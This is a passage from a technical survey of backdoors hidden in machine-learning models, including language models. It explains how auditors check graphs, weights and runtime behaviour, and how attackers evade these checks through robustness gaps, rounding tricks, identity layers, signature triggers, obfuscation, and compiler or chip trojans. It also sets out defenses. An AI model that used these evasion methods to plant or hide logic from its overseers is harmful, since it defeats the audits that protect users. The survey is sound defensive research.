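Computing time is not much of an obstacle. Checking even the largest models took less than 30 minutes on a cloud machine with 32 virtual processors, and a service operator needs to check each version only once.

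### Conditions on the proof

Each proof applies to one set of input sizes. An ONNX graph can read the size of its input, so an attacker could make the graph copy another user's row only when prompts are exactly 777 tokens long. At any other length, the row number is a harmless constant, and the model passes the check. Küchler and colleagues therefore advise checking every size a service will use.

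The proof also depends on software outside the graph. Küchler and colleagues assume that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, and that the server returns each answer to the right user and keeps users' caches separate. A compromised compiler could add a leak after the check. The analysis also relies on ONNX's validity checker, which has had limited formal verification, according to ONNX's list of known limitations. The proof does not cover timing leaks.

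### Why ordinary backdoors pass

The running example would pass the Batch Isolation Checker. The backdoor's trigger detector reads a user's tokens and changes the same user's answer, so every label still names only one user. To exclude this backdoor, the auditor would need a rule that f satisfies and g does not. But even in a text classifier without a backdoor, the scores should depend on every token, including the three that the detector reads, and nobody can list in advance which combinations of tokens may have a large effect.

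Batch isolation works as a rule because a model without a backdoor can satisfy it exactly. The model's designer can keep the rows of a batch separate at every step, whatever the weights are. Rules about what a model has learned can rarely be satisfied exactly. For example, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* considers the rule that an output must not depend at all on some secret part of the input. If the secret was correlated with anything in the training data, a trained network will usually break this rule, often by a tiny margin. A rule that allowed small effects would be more useful, but the paper's version of such a rule appears to be harder to check.

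Even the exact rule is hard to check in general. A solver has to compare two copies of the network that receive the same public input but different secrets. For ReLU networks this is co-NP-complete, as hard as proving that two networks are equivalent. The Batch Isolation Checker avoids this difficulty by tracking labels instead of values, which causes some false alarms.

A few models do have a rule that excludes some ordinary backdoors. For example, regulators require credit scoring to be monotonic, so a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. As an original example, suppose an attacker adds logic that lowers the score by 50 points for any applicant whose debt is exactly 12,345. Raising the debt from 12,344 to 12,345 then lowers the score, which breaks the rule, and a solver that finds the violation also finds the trigger. A backdoor that raises the score at 12,345 breaks the rule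 too, because the score drops again at 12,346. The auditor doesn't need a clean model or any idea of what the attacker wanted.

This protection covers only inputs that must move the score in a particular direction. A model with a backdoor triggered by a particular postcode can still pass, because its score can rise with debt for every postcode. Images and text have no comparable rule, because brightening a pixel or replacing a word doesn't have to move the output in a particular direction.

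### Forbidding paths that skip learned layers

No rule about the outputs excludes the running example, so an auditor could try a rule about the graph's structure, such as forbidding any path that skips learned layers. The exact wording matters because, as Childress and colleagues note, skip connections, which carry data around one or more layers, are a standard and harmless feature of networks such as ResNet. A ban on skipping any learned layer would therefore reject a large share of models that have no backdoor.

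A weaker rule requires every path from the input to the output to pass through at least one learned layer. To check it, the auditor labels the input "raw", removes the label at every learned layer, and rejects the graph if the label reaches an output. This check is an original adaptation of information-flow tracking. It takes one pass through the graph, and it accepts an ordinary ResNet because the first convolution removes the label before any skip connection begins.

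The running example fails this test because d(x) carries raw tokens straight to the scores. But the attacker can easily make the graph pass, with the backdoor intact, by sending the tokens through an extra layer whose stored weights leave them unchanged. The auditor could look for such weights, but weights that scramble the tokens reversibly would work equally well for the attacker.

Küchler and colleagues' trigger detector passes the rule unchanged because it reads the output of a learned attention layer. The rule would also reject legitimate models that use raw input near the output, as some game-playing programs do. A proof that a graph obeys the rule is therefore easy to obtain, but it is weak evidence that the graph has no backdoor.

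### Local robustness proofs

Verification tools for neural networks, such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou, usually prove a different property, local robustness. The auditor chooses an ordinary input and a small neighbourhood around it, such as all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool then tries to prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in that neighbourhood. Childress and colleagues describe this as a test for backdoors, because the proof must fail if the neighbourhood contains a trigger, and the tool may then return the triggered input.

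An attacker can evade a robustness proof by placing the trigger outside the region the proof covers. HiddenLayer's ResNet backdoor needs a red pixel, and turning a grey pixel red changes it by far more than a radius of 0.1 allows. A tool could therefore correctly prove robustness around a thousand ordinary photographs without covering any image that contains the trigger.

The same is true of text. Suppose the neighbourhood contains every text that differs from an ordinary one in at most two tokens. A text with none of the running example's trigger tokens in the right positions is three replacements away from the trigger, so the proof succeeds despite the backdoor. Allowing three replacements would expose this backdoor, but the attacker could have chosen a four-token trigger. Enlarging the neighbourhood further doesn't solve the problem, because even a classifier without a backdoor should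 change its answer when enough of the text changes.

For triggers of limited size, *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* replaces the neighbourhood with a patch whose pixels can take any values. If some patch works on 90% of images, it has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of working on all five images in a random set. The tool should then prove such a set safe at most about 41% of the time. If it succeeds clearly more often, no such patch exists, apart from a small chance of statistical error.

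For a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, trained on handwritten digits, this took between 95 and 188 rounds for each target class. The method would cover a red-pixel trigger, which fits in a one-pixel patch, if someone extended it to handle the comparison operators in the backdoor. It assumes that the same patch appears in the same place on every image, so it doesn't cover triggers that vary with the image. Models in current use are also far larger than this network.

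Scanners would still need to search for triggers even if robustness verifiers were faster. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that no scanner can find every patch trigger with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

### Proofs about the network that actually runs

Most robustness tools, like some equivalence checkers, analyze the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, so an attacker can exploit rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built backdoors that do so. One contains the sum

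2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, if the computer works from left to right. The backdoor's trigger is therefore the computer and not the input. With one precision, a network for handwritten digits classified 98.11% of test images correctly, and with the other, 0.11%.

Another of their backdoors responds to the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can change with the batch size. On one graphics processor, the same network got 0.11% of images right when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time.

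Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All of them found the easiest order-based backdoor but missed the hardest one and the precision-based backdoor. A proof that rules these out would have to cover the precision and every order of operations that the deployed system might use. Szász and colleagues expect this to be practical only with strong assumptions about that system, such as a fixed order of operations.

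Label tracking is much less exposed to this problem. A sum has the same label regardless of the order or precision of the addition, so rounding can't make a user's data appear in a row whose label excludes it.

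## Can anything replace the missing original?

Comparing a model with its original is the most reliable way to find added logic, but few people who download a model have the original. An original supplies the expected topology (which operations the graph contains and how they connect), weights, and behaviour (the right output for each input), but most methods need only part of this information.

| Method | Expected topology | Expected weights | Expected behaviour |
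|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Graph comparison | Yes | No, except for constants used by the added logic | No |
| Equivalence proof | Yes | No, if the checker treats weights as unknowns | No |
| Trigger testing | No | No | Yes, to recognise a wrong output |
| Structural analysis | Only a general idea of normal designs | No | No |
| Timing | Yes, to know the normal running time | No | No |
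| Hidden-state monitoring | No | No | Yes, the model's usual hidden states |
| Proof of a property | No | No | Only one rule |

An architectural backdoor changes the topology, so a trusted topology is enough for the two strongest methods, graph comparison and equivalence proofs.

### What golden-free methods for chips still trust

A company that sends its own design to an outside factory may trust the design but have no trusted chip, because every chip comes from that factory. Many hardware methods described as "golden-free" address this situation, so they work without a trusted chip but still need the trusted design.

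One approach is to compare parts of a chip with each other. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Vaikuntapu, Sahula and Bhargava, 2022) pairs each signal path that might contain a trojan with another path on the same chip that has the same number and types of gates. Suppose a signal should take 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) along the suspect path and 120 along the reference path. If all the chip's transistors are 10% slow, the times are 110 and 132. If a trojan gate also adds 20 picoseconds to the suspect path, the times become 130 and 132, which a uniform slowdown can't produce. In simulations, the method detected every trojan, with a false positive rate below 3%.

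Vaikuntapu and colleagues choose the pairs from a golden netlist. They set the alarm threshold using models of manufacturing variation that the factory provides, even though the factory is the suspect. A dishonest factory could overstate the variation, which would make the test too lenient.

Another approach is to predict how long each signal should take. Design software already estimates this, but finished chips deviate from the estimates, partly because factories keep adjusting their processes. Vakil, Behnia and colleagues (2020), in *LASCA*, trained a small neural network to predict the deviation from 48 features of a path, such as its number of gates and the length of its wires. They flag a path if it is slower than predicted by more than four times the network's typical error. In one set of simulations, this threshold was between 27 and 39 picoseconds, while a simple NAND gate adds about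 45. The method found between 80% and 89% of payloads in three simulated circuits. (The results table mixes percentages and fractions, so the false positive rate is unclear.)

Vakil and colleagues train the network on the suspect chips and assume that all of them contain the trojan. This works because a trojan affects only a few paths. Including 40 infected paths in a training set of thousands made no noticeable difference. Most of a chip is unaltered and can therefore serve as a reference for the rest, as long as the original design and its timing estimates are trustworthy.

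A company that buys a finished chip has no trusted design to compare it with. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) addresses this case by recording one chip's electromagnetic emissions during many encryptions and using an algorithm to sort the recordings into groups. Two clearly separate groups suggest that the chip sometimes behaves differently. The reference is the chip's own usual behaviour, so the trojan has to activate during some of the recordings. In one test, the trojan switched on halfway through 1,000 encryptions and stayed on. Tahghigh and Salmani expect a trojan to appear in as few as 2% to 5% of recordings, but their rule flags a chip only if at least about 20% look abnormal, so it would miss such a trojan.

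The classifier that Yasaei and colleagues trained on circuit graphs also works without a trusted design. Its reference is a training set of 132 designs, 47 clean and 85 infected. A user has to trust the labels and hope that the suspect design resembles the examples. The researchers tested the classifier on each type of circuit after training it on the others. It generally did better on the three encryption circuits than on a processor and a communications circuit, because more of the training examples resembled the encryption circuits. The trojans in two of the encryption circuits came from other circuits in the collection, which also made the test easier.

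### Comparing the layers of one model

A model graph also has parts that should match each other. Most language models repeat the same block of operations dozens of times with different weights, so an auditor can compare the blocks. (This is an original adaptation, not a published method.) The comparison can be exact because operators don't vary the way transistors do.

Comparing a model's blocks with one another would reveal the steering backdoor that Briglia and colleagues added to a single layer of Qwen3-VL. It would miss the running example, because the extra nodes in g(x) = f(x) + c·d(x) come after the last block. An attacker could also evade the comparison by adding the same operations to every block. Some legitimate models alternate between two or more types of block, so the auditor has to compare each block with others of its type.

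### The published architecture

For many models, the public definition in Hugging Face's library is a much better reference. According to *Transformers*, the library centralises model definitions so that the whole field agrees on them, and many other programs for training and running models use the same definitions.

If an ONNX release is supposed to be a standard 12-layer text classifier, the auditor can build that architecture from the library, export it to ONNX and compare the two graphs. The library's copy can have random weights, because the comparison covers only the operations. If f in the running example has a standard architecture, the auditor finds the same ten or so added nodes as in a comparison with f itself.

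The exact number of models with a public definition is hard to determine. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (December 2025) counted over 400 architectures and more than 750,000 compatible sets of weights. That is about 36% of the 2.1 million repositories that Siddiq and colleagues counted on the site around the same time. The library's documentation now gives a figure of over a million. An earlier study, *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024), matched 103,092 of 239,422 models (43%) to one of 175 known types. Some of the others probably had standard architectures but incomplete descriptions.

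Few releases on the large sites need custom code. Siddiq and colleagues found that 1.74% of repositories on Hugging Face, 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope do. All 42 repositories on two much smaller sites, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, have custom code. About half of the repositories on Hugging Face fall into neither group, so the figures don't show whether their architectures have a trusted public definition.

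The auditor shouldn't rely on a model's name to find its architecture. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) reports that names are inconsistent and can describe architectures inadequately. The settings file is a better guide. An attacker can falsify it, but this gains them little, because the released graph would then differ even more from the library's version.

The public definition is most useful when a release includes its own graph, as an ONNX export does, or its own code for an architecture the library already defines.

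### Loading the weights into a clean architecture

An auditor with a trusted copy of the architecture can load the downloaded weights into it instead of running the released graph. This leaves out any operations that an attacker added to the graph. Hugging Face's library loads ordinary models this way.

In the running example, the auditor copies the classifier's weights out of g and loads them into the library's architecture, which produces f. That architecture doesn't include the trigger detector d or the payload c, so both are removed without the auditor needing to know that they existed. This would work even if d were too complicated for a solver to analyze.

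The clean architecture should work as well as the released one on ordinary inputs. Langford and colleagues showed that an exact detector doesn't affect the trained weights, so removing it doesn't reduce accuracy. Removing a faint detector might, but they only tested adding faint detectors to a clean network.

The method has several limits:

- It keeps any backdoor that is in the weights.
- The auditor must not let the release supply the architecture. The library has a setting called "trust_remote_code" that runs the release's own model code, including any backdoor in it.
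- Exporters often rename, merge or quantise weights, so the auditor may have to work out where each array belongs.
- Weights can fit an architecture that is slightly wrong. A convolution's weights have the same shape whether its filter moves one pixel at a time or two, but the outputs differ. The auditor should therefore check that the rebuilt model and the release agree on ordinary inputs.

That agreement shows the auditor has rebuilt the model correctly, but not that the release is clean, because f and g also agree on ordinary inputs. Arrays that don't fit anywhere in the clean architecture are more informative. They may be harmless leftovers from the exporter, but a stored steering vector would be among them.

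### Reviewed source code and sibling releases

If no library defines the architecture, the auditor may still have the source code the developer exported the model from. They can review the code, export the graph again and compare every other exported copy against this reference. Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep an accurate specification of the original architecture for this purpose.

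Software can reduce the amount of code to review. Siddiq and colleagues traced which Python files could run when a user loads a model with custom code. Only 67,009 of 128,487 files could run, so a reviewer could skip nearly half. A review covers only one version of the code. Hugging Face advises users to load custom models from a fixed version in case the code changes later.

The new reference is only as good as the review. In the two user studies of architectural backdoors, reviewers who had a few minutes per model missed most of the backdoors. A professional review would take longer, but one careful review could serve everyone who uses the architecture.

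Other releases in the same family can also serve as a reference. Many people publish fine-tuned or converted copies of popular models, usually with the same operations. If nine ONNX exports of a model have the same graph and the tenth has ten extra nodes, the auditor can inspect those nodes first. The auditor can also compare models of different sizes block by block, because they often differ only in the number and width of their layers.

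Sibling comparison is well suited to detecting what Siddiq and colleagues call a malicious fork, in which someone copies a clean model, alters its code and uploads it as an improved version. The comparison fails if the family's original developer inserted the backdoor, because every sibling then has it. It can also fail if the siblings aren't independent, because ten uploaders who copied the same model code, or used the same compromised exporter, provide little more evidence than one.

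Vakil and colleagues could detect trojans even if every chip had one, because they compared the chips with a trusted design. An auditor who has only sibling networks lacks such a design and has to assume that at least one sibling is clean.

### Designs without a trusted definition

Even well-known architectures exist in several accepted versions. The community version of ResNet18 that Langford and colleagues cite, for example, has a different first layer from the original, suited to small images. One of the other differences they list doesn't apply to ResNet18, because it concerns "bottleneck" blocks, which only deeper members of the family, such as ResNet50, have.

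Such differences make a mismatch weak evidence of an attack, but the reference is still useful. The auditor can compare the release with each accepted version and accept it if it matches any of them. If none matches, the closest one still narrows the search. A different filter size or step length is easy to distinguish from a new path from the input to the class scores.

Architectures found by automated search are a harder case because no earlier version of the design exists. A program assembles many candidate networks from a set of building blocks and keeps the one that scores best. Childress and colleagues describe attacks that reward the search for choosing vulnerable designs or put a malicious block in the set. An auditor who repeats the search with the same reward and blocks may reproduce the backdoor. Reviewing the blocks could expose a malicious one, but not a harmful combination of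 ordinary blocks.

An ONNX file may also name a custom operator that has no public definition and runs only in the publisher's software. The auditor then has no trusted implementation to substitute, and the graph doesn't show what the operator does. Unless the publisher provides readable code, the auditor would have to reconstruct the operation from a compiled program.

New language models often come with their own code. Siddiq and colleagues found that the number of repositories with custom code created each month on Hugging Face rose from double digits in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. An auditor can still compare a new design with the most similar known one, which may leave only a few unfamiliar components to examine.

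For designs with no reference, Langford and colleagues suggest adding small trainable layers before the input and after the output, to distort a trigger before it reaches the detector. They found that even simple convolutional layers disrupted their backdoors while largely preserving accuracy. Like reloading the weights, this is meant to disable the logic without finding it, but the logic stays in the model. The method also doesn't apply directly to the running example, because d reads whole-number tokens, which a trainable layer can't distort slightly.

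### When the library is the problem

A trusted definition can contain a backdoor. In December 2022, attackers hijacked a component used by the nightly (test) builds of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Langford and colleagues note that many users had to reinstall the software. The incident shows that attackers can reach software that developers trust, although it didn't involve an architectural backdoor.

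An attacker could also openly contribute a backdoored definition to a library. Hugging Face says its library grew from 40 architectures to over 400 in five years. If a model's developer writes the definition, the public reference and the release come from the same source, and only the library's reviewers can stop a dishonest developer's backdoor from reaching users.

A compromised library hides a backdoor from the comparison only if its definition contains the same added logic as the release. If only one of them has a backdoor, the graphs differ. Reloading the weights is riskier, because the auditor runs whatever the library contains.

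Comparing two independently written implementations would reduce the risk. Emerge, an equivalence checker by Zhan and colleagues, already compares models in Transformers with their counterparts in vLLM. But Hugging Face lists vLLM among the programs that use definitions from Transformers. Auditors can find fewer independent implementations as more programs share one definition.

### How far the lack of a reference matters

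An auditor usually has no trusted reference for the weights of a downloaded model. Reproducing them would require the training data, the exact training procedure and often an enormous amount of computing. Labelled examples and benchmark scores only partly describe the expected behaviour, and the inputs behind them are unlikely to contain the trigger.

The claim is much weaker for topology. Hundreds of thousands of models use architectures with public definitions, whereas the buyer of a proprietary chip block usually has no public netlist to compare it with. The auditor of a standard model is therefore more like a company checking manufactured chips against its own design than like the buyer of a block.

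For a standard architecture, the auditor can compare the released graph with the public definition, or load the weights into that definition and discard the released graph. For a new design, the auditor must either trust a review of the code or use methods that need no reference, such as structural analysis and searching for the trigger with a solver. An attacker who wants to avoid comparison therefore has a reason to present the backdoor as part of a new architecture.

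## Can the logic be hidden from every inspection?

The methods that work without a reference rely on the attacker leaving traces, such as an idle node, an unexpected path or a stored constant that reveals the trigger. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors leave much less evidence. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. The paper makes the strongest case against relying on detection, but only one of its two main theorems concerns added logic.

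Both theorems use the same definition. An honest training algorithm produces a classifier h. The attacker's algorithm produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can turn any input into a nearby one that h̃ classifies differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell, noticeably better than guessing, which training algorithm produced a given classifier. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. In the black-box version, the detector can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In the white-box version, it receives the complete model, with every weight and connection.

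### A trigger that nobody can find

The black-box theorem applies to every training algorithm. It assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, and they do if one-way functions exist. The attacker must control the finished model but not the training data.

Model publishers use signatures to show who released a file, and here a signature serves as the trigger. The attacker treats each input as a message w, a desired answer y and a signature σ, which can sit in digits that hardly affect the input's meaning. The backdoored model is

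h̃(w, y, σ) = y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The model contains the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them. An auditor who can read the whole graph would still have to forge a signature to find any input on which h̃ and h differ. A solver that recovers the trigger of the running example would therefore fail here. Captured triggers don't help either, because someone who has seen many signed inputs still can't sign a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

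The theorem shows that trigger testing fails if the attacker uses a signature, because no practical search will activate the backdoor, however well the auditor chooses the inputs.

### Why an auditor can still see the check

A backdoor's logic can be visible even when nobody can find its trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model, and they accept that such a reader may recognise it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider the check easy to discover.

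As an original example, suppose the attacker replaces the trigger detector in the running example with a signature check v(x), so that the model computes f(x) + c·v(x). A search for idle nodes still flags the final addition, and tracing the raw tokens still reveals a path around the classifier. The auditor can then set v(x) to 1 in a copy of the graph and see which answer c favours, without forging a signature. But the auditor can't produce an input that demonstrates the attack, so the case against the publisher must rely on the structure alone.

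Goldwasser and colleagues describe signature schemes whose check fits into a network four layers deep, so it adds no depth to most models. They expect this check to look more natural than a general-purpose one, but they couldn't prove that it is undetectable. It still needs the exact digits of the input and a switch between two answers at the output.

They also proved that an attacker can make any network immune to fine-tuning. The construction runs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same. Every gradient is therefore zero, and fine-tuning changes nothing. The construction isn't stealthy, because an auditor would notice three identical copies in the graph and a user would notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

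An attacker can hide the check better by moving it from the graph into the weights, since ordinary network layers can compute any logic circuit with suitable weights. Eggen and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that compiles cryptographic functions into a language model's weights. No efficient search can find its trigger, even with full access to the model, although Eggen and colleagues say the construction falls short of white-box undetectability. A graph audit could miss this backdoor because its layers can use the same operations as the rest of the model. But retraining from scratch would erase the logic, so the attacker loses the main advantage of an architectural backdoor.

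### Changes to the weights that no efficient test can find

The white-box theorem gives the auditor everything, including the training data, but it covers only particular training methods. The main one is random Fourier features, which produces a classifier of the form

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

The vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker has to run this algorithm faithfully on the client's data and controls only the random numbers.

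The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns. For example, cos(2π(t + 3.5)) = −cos(2πt). Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer changes sign too.

The proof shows that an efficient test for these vectors would also solve two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to find the length of the shortest vector between grid points, and the other is to find a full set of short vectors, in both cases approximately. The theorem assumes that at least one of the two is too hard for any efficient quantum algorithm. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on similar assumptions. The theorem also makes the technical assumption that training leaves no input too close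 to the boundary between the two classes. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one layer of random ReLUs, under a different assumption.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the attack with two standard Python libraries (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. Some other test might still detect the backdoor, but the implementation shows that the attack needs no special cryptographic software.

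*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extend these ideas to deeper networks, as does the 2026 paper by Eggen and colleagues.

| Source | Models covered | What the attacker changes | Why detection should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One layer of random features | The random numbers in that layer | Proof, if lattice problems are hard |
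| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and restricted later layers | The random numbers in the first layer | Proof that holds even against unlimited computing power |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Weights in the fully connected layers | Proof, if a faint pattern in random data is hard to detect |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet18 and Vision Transformer | Weights in the output layer | Conjecture |

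The results differ in what the attacker gains. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, but it doesn't make the model give a chosen answer. They also point out that someone without the key to the random Fourier features backdoor can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as inputs made with the key.

Choudhary and colleagues come closest to models that people use, with attack success rates above 93% on CIFAR-10. But their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a fair detector has to accept it. Their argument works if false alarms about noisy models matter. If honest publishers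 never add noise, an auditor could treat it as suspicious.

None of the attacks in the table adds an operation to the released graph. Eggen and colleagues insert an extra layer during training but merge it into the output layer before release. The white-box proofs therefore show that a model with a clean graph may still have a backdoor, not that an attacker can hide added logic. They also show that an attacker has little reason to change the graph if the backdoor doesn't need to survive retraining.

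### Obfuscated models

Obfuscation could threaten structural analysis more directly. It makes a program's workings very hard to understand without changing the function the program computes. One well-studied form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

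Goldwasser and colleagues noted that this guarantee alone doesn't hide a backdoor, because backdoored and clean models differ on triggered inputs. A standard cryptographic argument avoids this problem with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short key into a long string that looks random. Suppose the added logic acts only when the generator turns part of the input into a stored string s.

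1. If s is truly random and much longer than the key, almost certainly no key produces it. The logic can never act, so the program computes the same function as the clean model and obfuscation hides the difference.
2. If the attacker instead makes s from a secret key, the logic can act. But nobody can efficiently distinguish this s from a random one.
3. The obfuscated backdoored model therefore looks like the obfuscated model with inactive logic, which looks like the obfuscated clean model.

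*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves that an attacker can plant a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The result covers any training method. The attacker turns the network into a logic circuit, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network. Here the hidden part is conditional logic, which an auditor cannot recognise even by reading every operation.

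The theorem assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models too, so the auditor has to tell an obfuscated backdoored model from an obfuscated clean one. Kalavasis and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that companies have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. Bogdanov and colleagues reply that the honest models in this setting are contrived and that the obfuscation is far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues themselves describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

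For released models, the critics have the better argument at present. A classifier built as a huge scrambled circuit would match no public architecture, and an auditor could reject it without knowing whether it contains a backdoor. A developer who publishes weights for others to fine-tune also has little to gain from making them unreadable. This could change if obfuscation with low overhead became common, or if developers began to ship scrambled graphs to protect their designs. Simpler obfuscation methods already exist, but they have no proof of security, so an auditor might be able to undo them.

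In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked whether having the suspicious input as well as the model helps a defender detect a backdoor. In their game, the trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker alters a function so that it gives a wrong answer on that input and almost no others. The defender receives either the altered function with the trigger or the original function with a random input, and must say which it has received.

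The defender can win if the function belongs to a class that can be learned efficiently from examples. The defender learns the function from the model's answers to random inputs, predicts the answer to the suspicious input and checks whether the model's answer matches. For small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, one defence is as fast as running the tree once. But for logic circuits in general, no efficient defence exists if indistinguishability obfuscation and a standard cryptographic tool both exist. Monitors that check a model in use therefore can't be guaranteed to work on every graph, although they may work well on graphs that nobody has obfuscated.

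### Backdoors added after the audit

An attacker can also leave the released files clean and add the backdoor during compilation. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert malicious code into a program whose source is clean. Clifford and colleagues did the same for neural networks with ImpNet, using a modified version of TVM, a widely used compiler. The attack always succeeded on triggered inputs and never changed the output on clean ones.

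Clifford and colleagues then examined an infected language model, BERT, with Ghidra, a tool for analyzing machine code. The program's top-level control flow was the same as in a clean version, but one function called three additional functions, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. Their names hinted at their purpose, but an attacker who distributes a compiled model can remove names, and Ghidra already had no proper name for 114 of the program's functions. They judged detection from the compiled model "intractable in general, but possible with prior knowledge of the precise attack".

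This judgment is reasonable for someone who has only the machine code. However, the 600 extra lines make that function 5% longer, which would stand out beside the output of a clean compiler. A user who has the original model can make this comparison by compiling it with a trusted copy of TVM. TVM can also keep the top-level graph in readable form, a mode Clifford and colleagues avoided because it would have made the backdoor easier to see. They recommend that users of safety-critical models reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

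A backdoor can also be hidden in the chip that runs the model. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) added a hardware trojan to a commercial accelerator, a circuit that speeds up neural networks. When the accelerator runs a particular traffic-sign classifier, the trojan replaces 30 of the model's weights (0.069%) as they enter the circuit. With a trigger covering 6.25% of the picture, the classifier mistook stop signs for right-of-way signs 78.15% of the time. The circuit grew by 0.24% and ran at the same speed. The model file never changes and contains no backdoor for hash checks, signature checks or graph audits to detect.

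The attack requires unusual access. Someone has to alter the chip's design before or during manufacture, then obtain the model and program the trojan in the finished device. Warnecke and colleagues think states and large companies could manage this.

They suggest comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same quantised model running in software. This may be easier than it sounds, because the trojan replaces the weights for every input, not only triggered ones. Accelerators of this type use fixed-point arithmetic, so if the software reproduces it exactly, any difference in the scores is suspicious even without the trigger. Shuffling the order in which weights enter the chip would also prevent the trojan from replacing the intended weights, but wouldn't reveal it.

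### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since no inspection can exclude every backdoor, Choudhary and colleagues want researchers to focus on methods that disable backdoors without detecting them. This provably works for some tasks. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) start with a program that adds two numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels u.

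The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the process with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who plants a wrong answer for one particular x and y gains nothing, because the program almost never receives that pair.

The same idea works for a model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for tasks whose true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and for a class of yes-or-no tasks that includes shallow decision trees. The method only queries the model, so it works whether the backdoor is in the graph, the weights or the compiled program. It makes assumptions only about the task and none about the model, which the attacker controls. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or answering questions fits these patterns,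 so the results are a first step towards a defence for models that do those tasks.

A simpler defence, which the 2022 paper analyzes, is to average the model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of the input. This disables triggers that change the input by less than the alterations do. Larger alterations disable more triggers but make the answers worse, and an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design a stronger trigger. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one, so averaging doesn't help.

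In the running example, suppose the user runs each text many times, replaces a random 30% of the tokens each time and takes the most common answer. All three trigger tokens survive in 0.7³, or about 34%, of the runs, so the most common answer is the correct one if f can still classify the damaged texts correctly. A one-token trigger would survive in 70% of the runs, making the attacker's answer the most common.

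The random Fourier features attack has a more direct remedy, because the attacker controls only the random numbers. The client can supply those numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The remedy also works only if the client can specify the whole training procedure, which someone who downloads a finished model can't do.

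### Restricting and isolating the model

A company could refuse to run any graph that uses operators outside an approved list. This would exclude custom operators, whose code the graph doesn't show, and make the remaining graph easier to analyze. It wouldn't exclude conditional logic. For two bits a and b, 1 − ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 0 when both bits are 1, and 1 otherwise. This is a NAND gate built from addition and ReLU, two operators that nearly every network needs. A useful restriction must therefore cover how the operators connect, not only which ones appear. The strictest version accepts only known architectures, which has the same effect as loading the weights into a trusted one.

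Isolation limits the damage a backdoor can do. If a server processes each user's request separately, a backdoor can't copy data between users in a batch, but the server loses the efficiency of batching. Clearing the cache between conversations removes any marker the backdoor stored there. Blocking network access keeps code in the release from sending data to the attacker.

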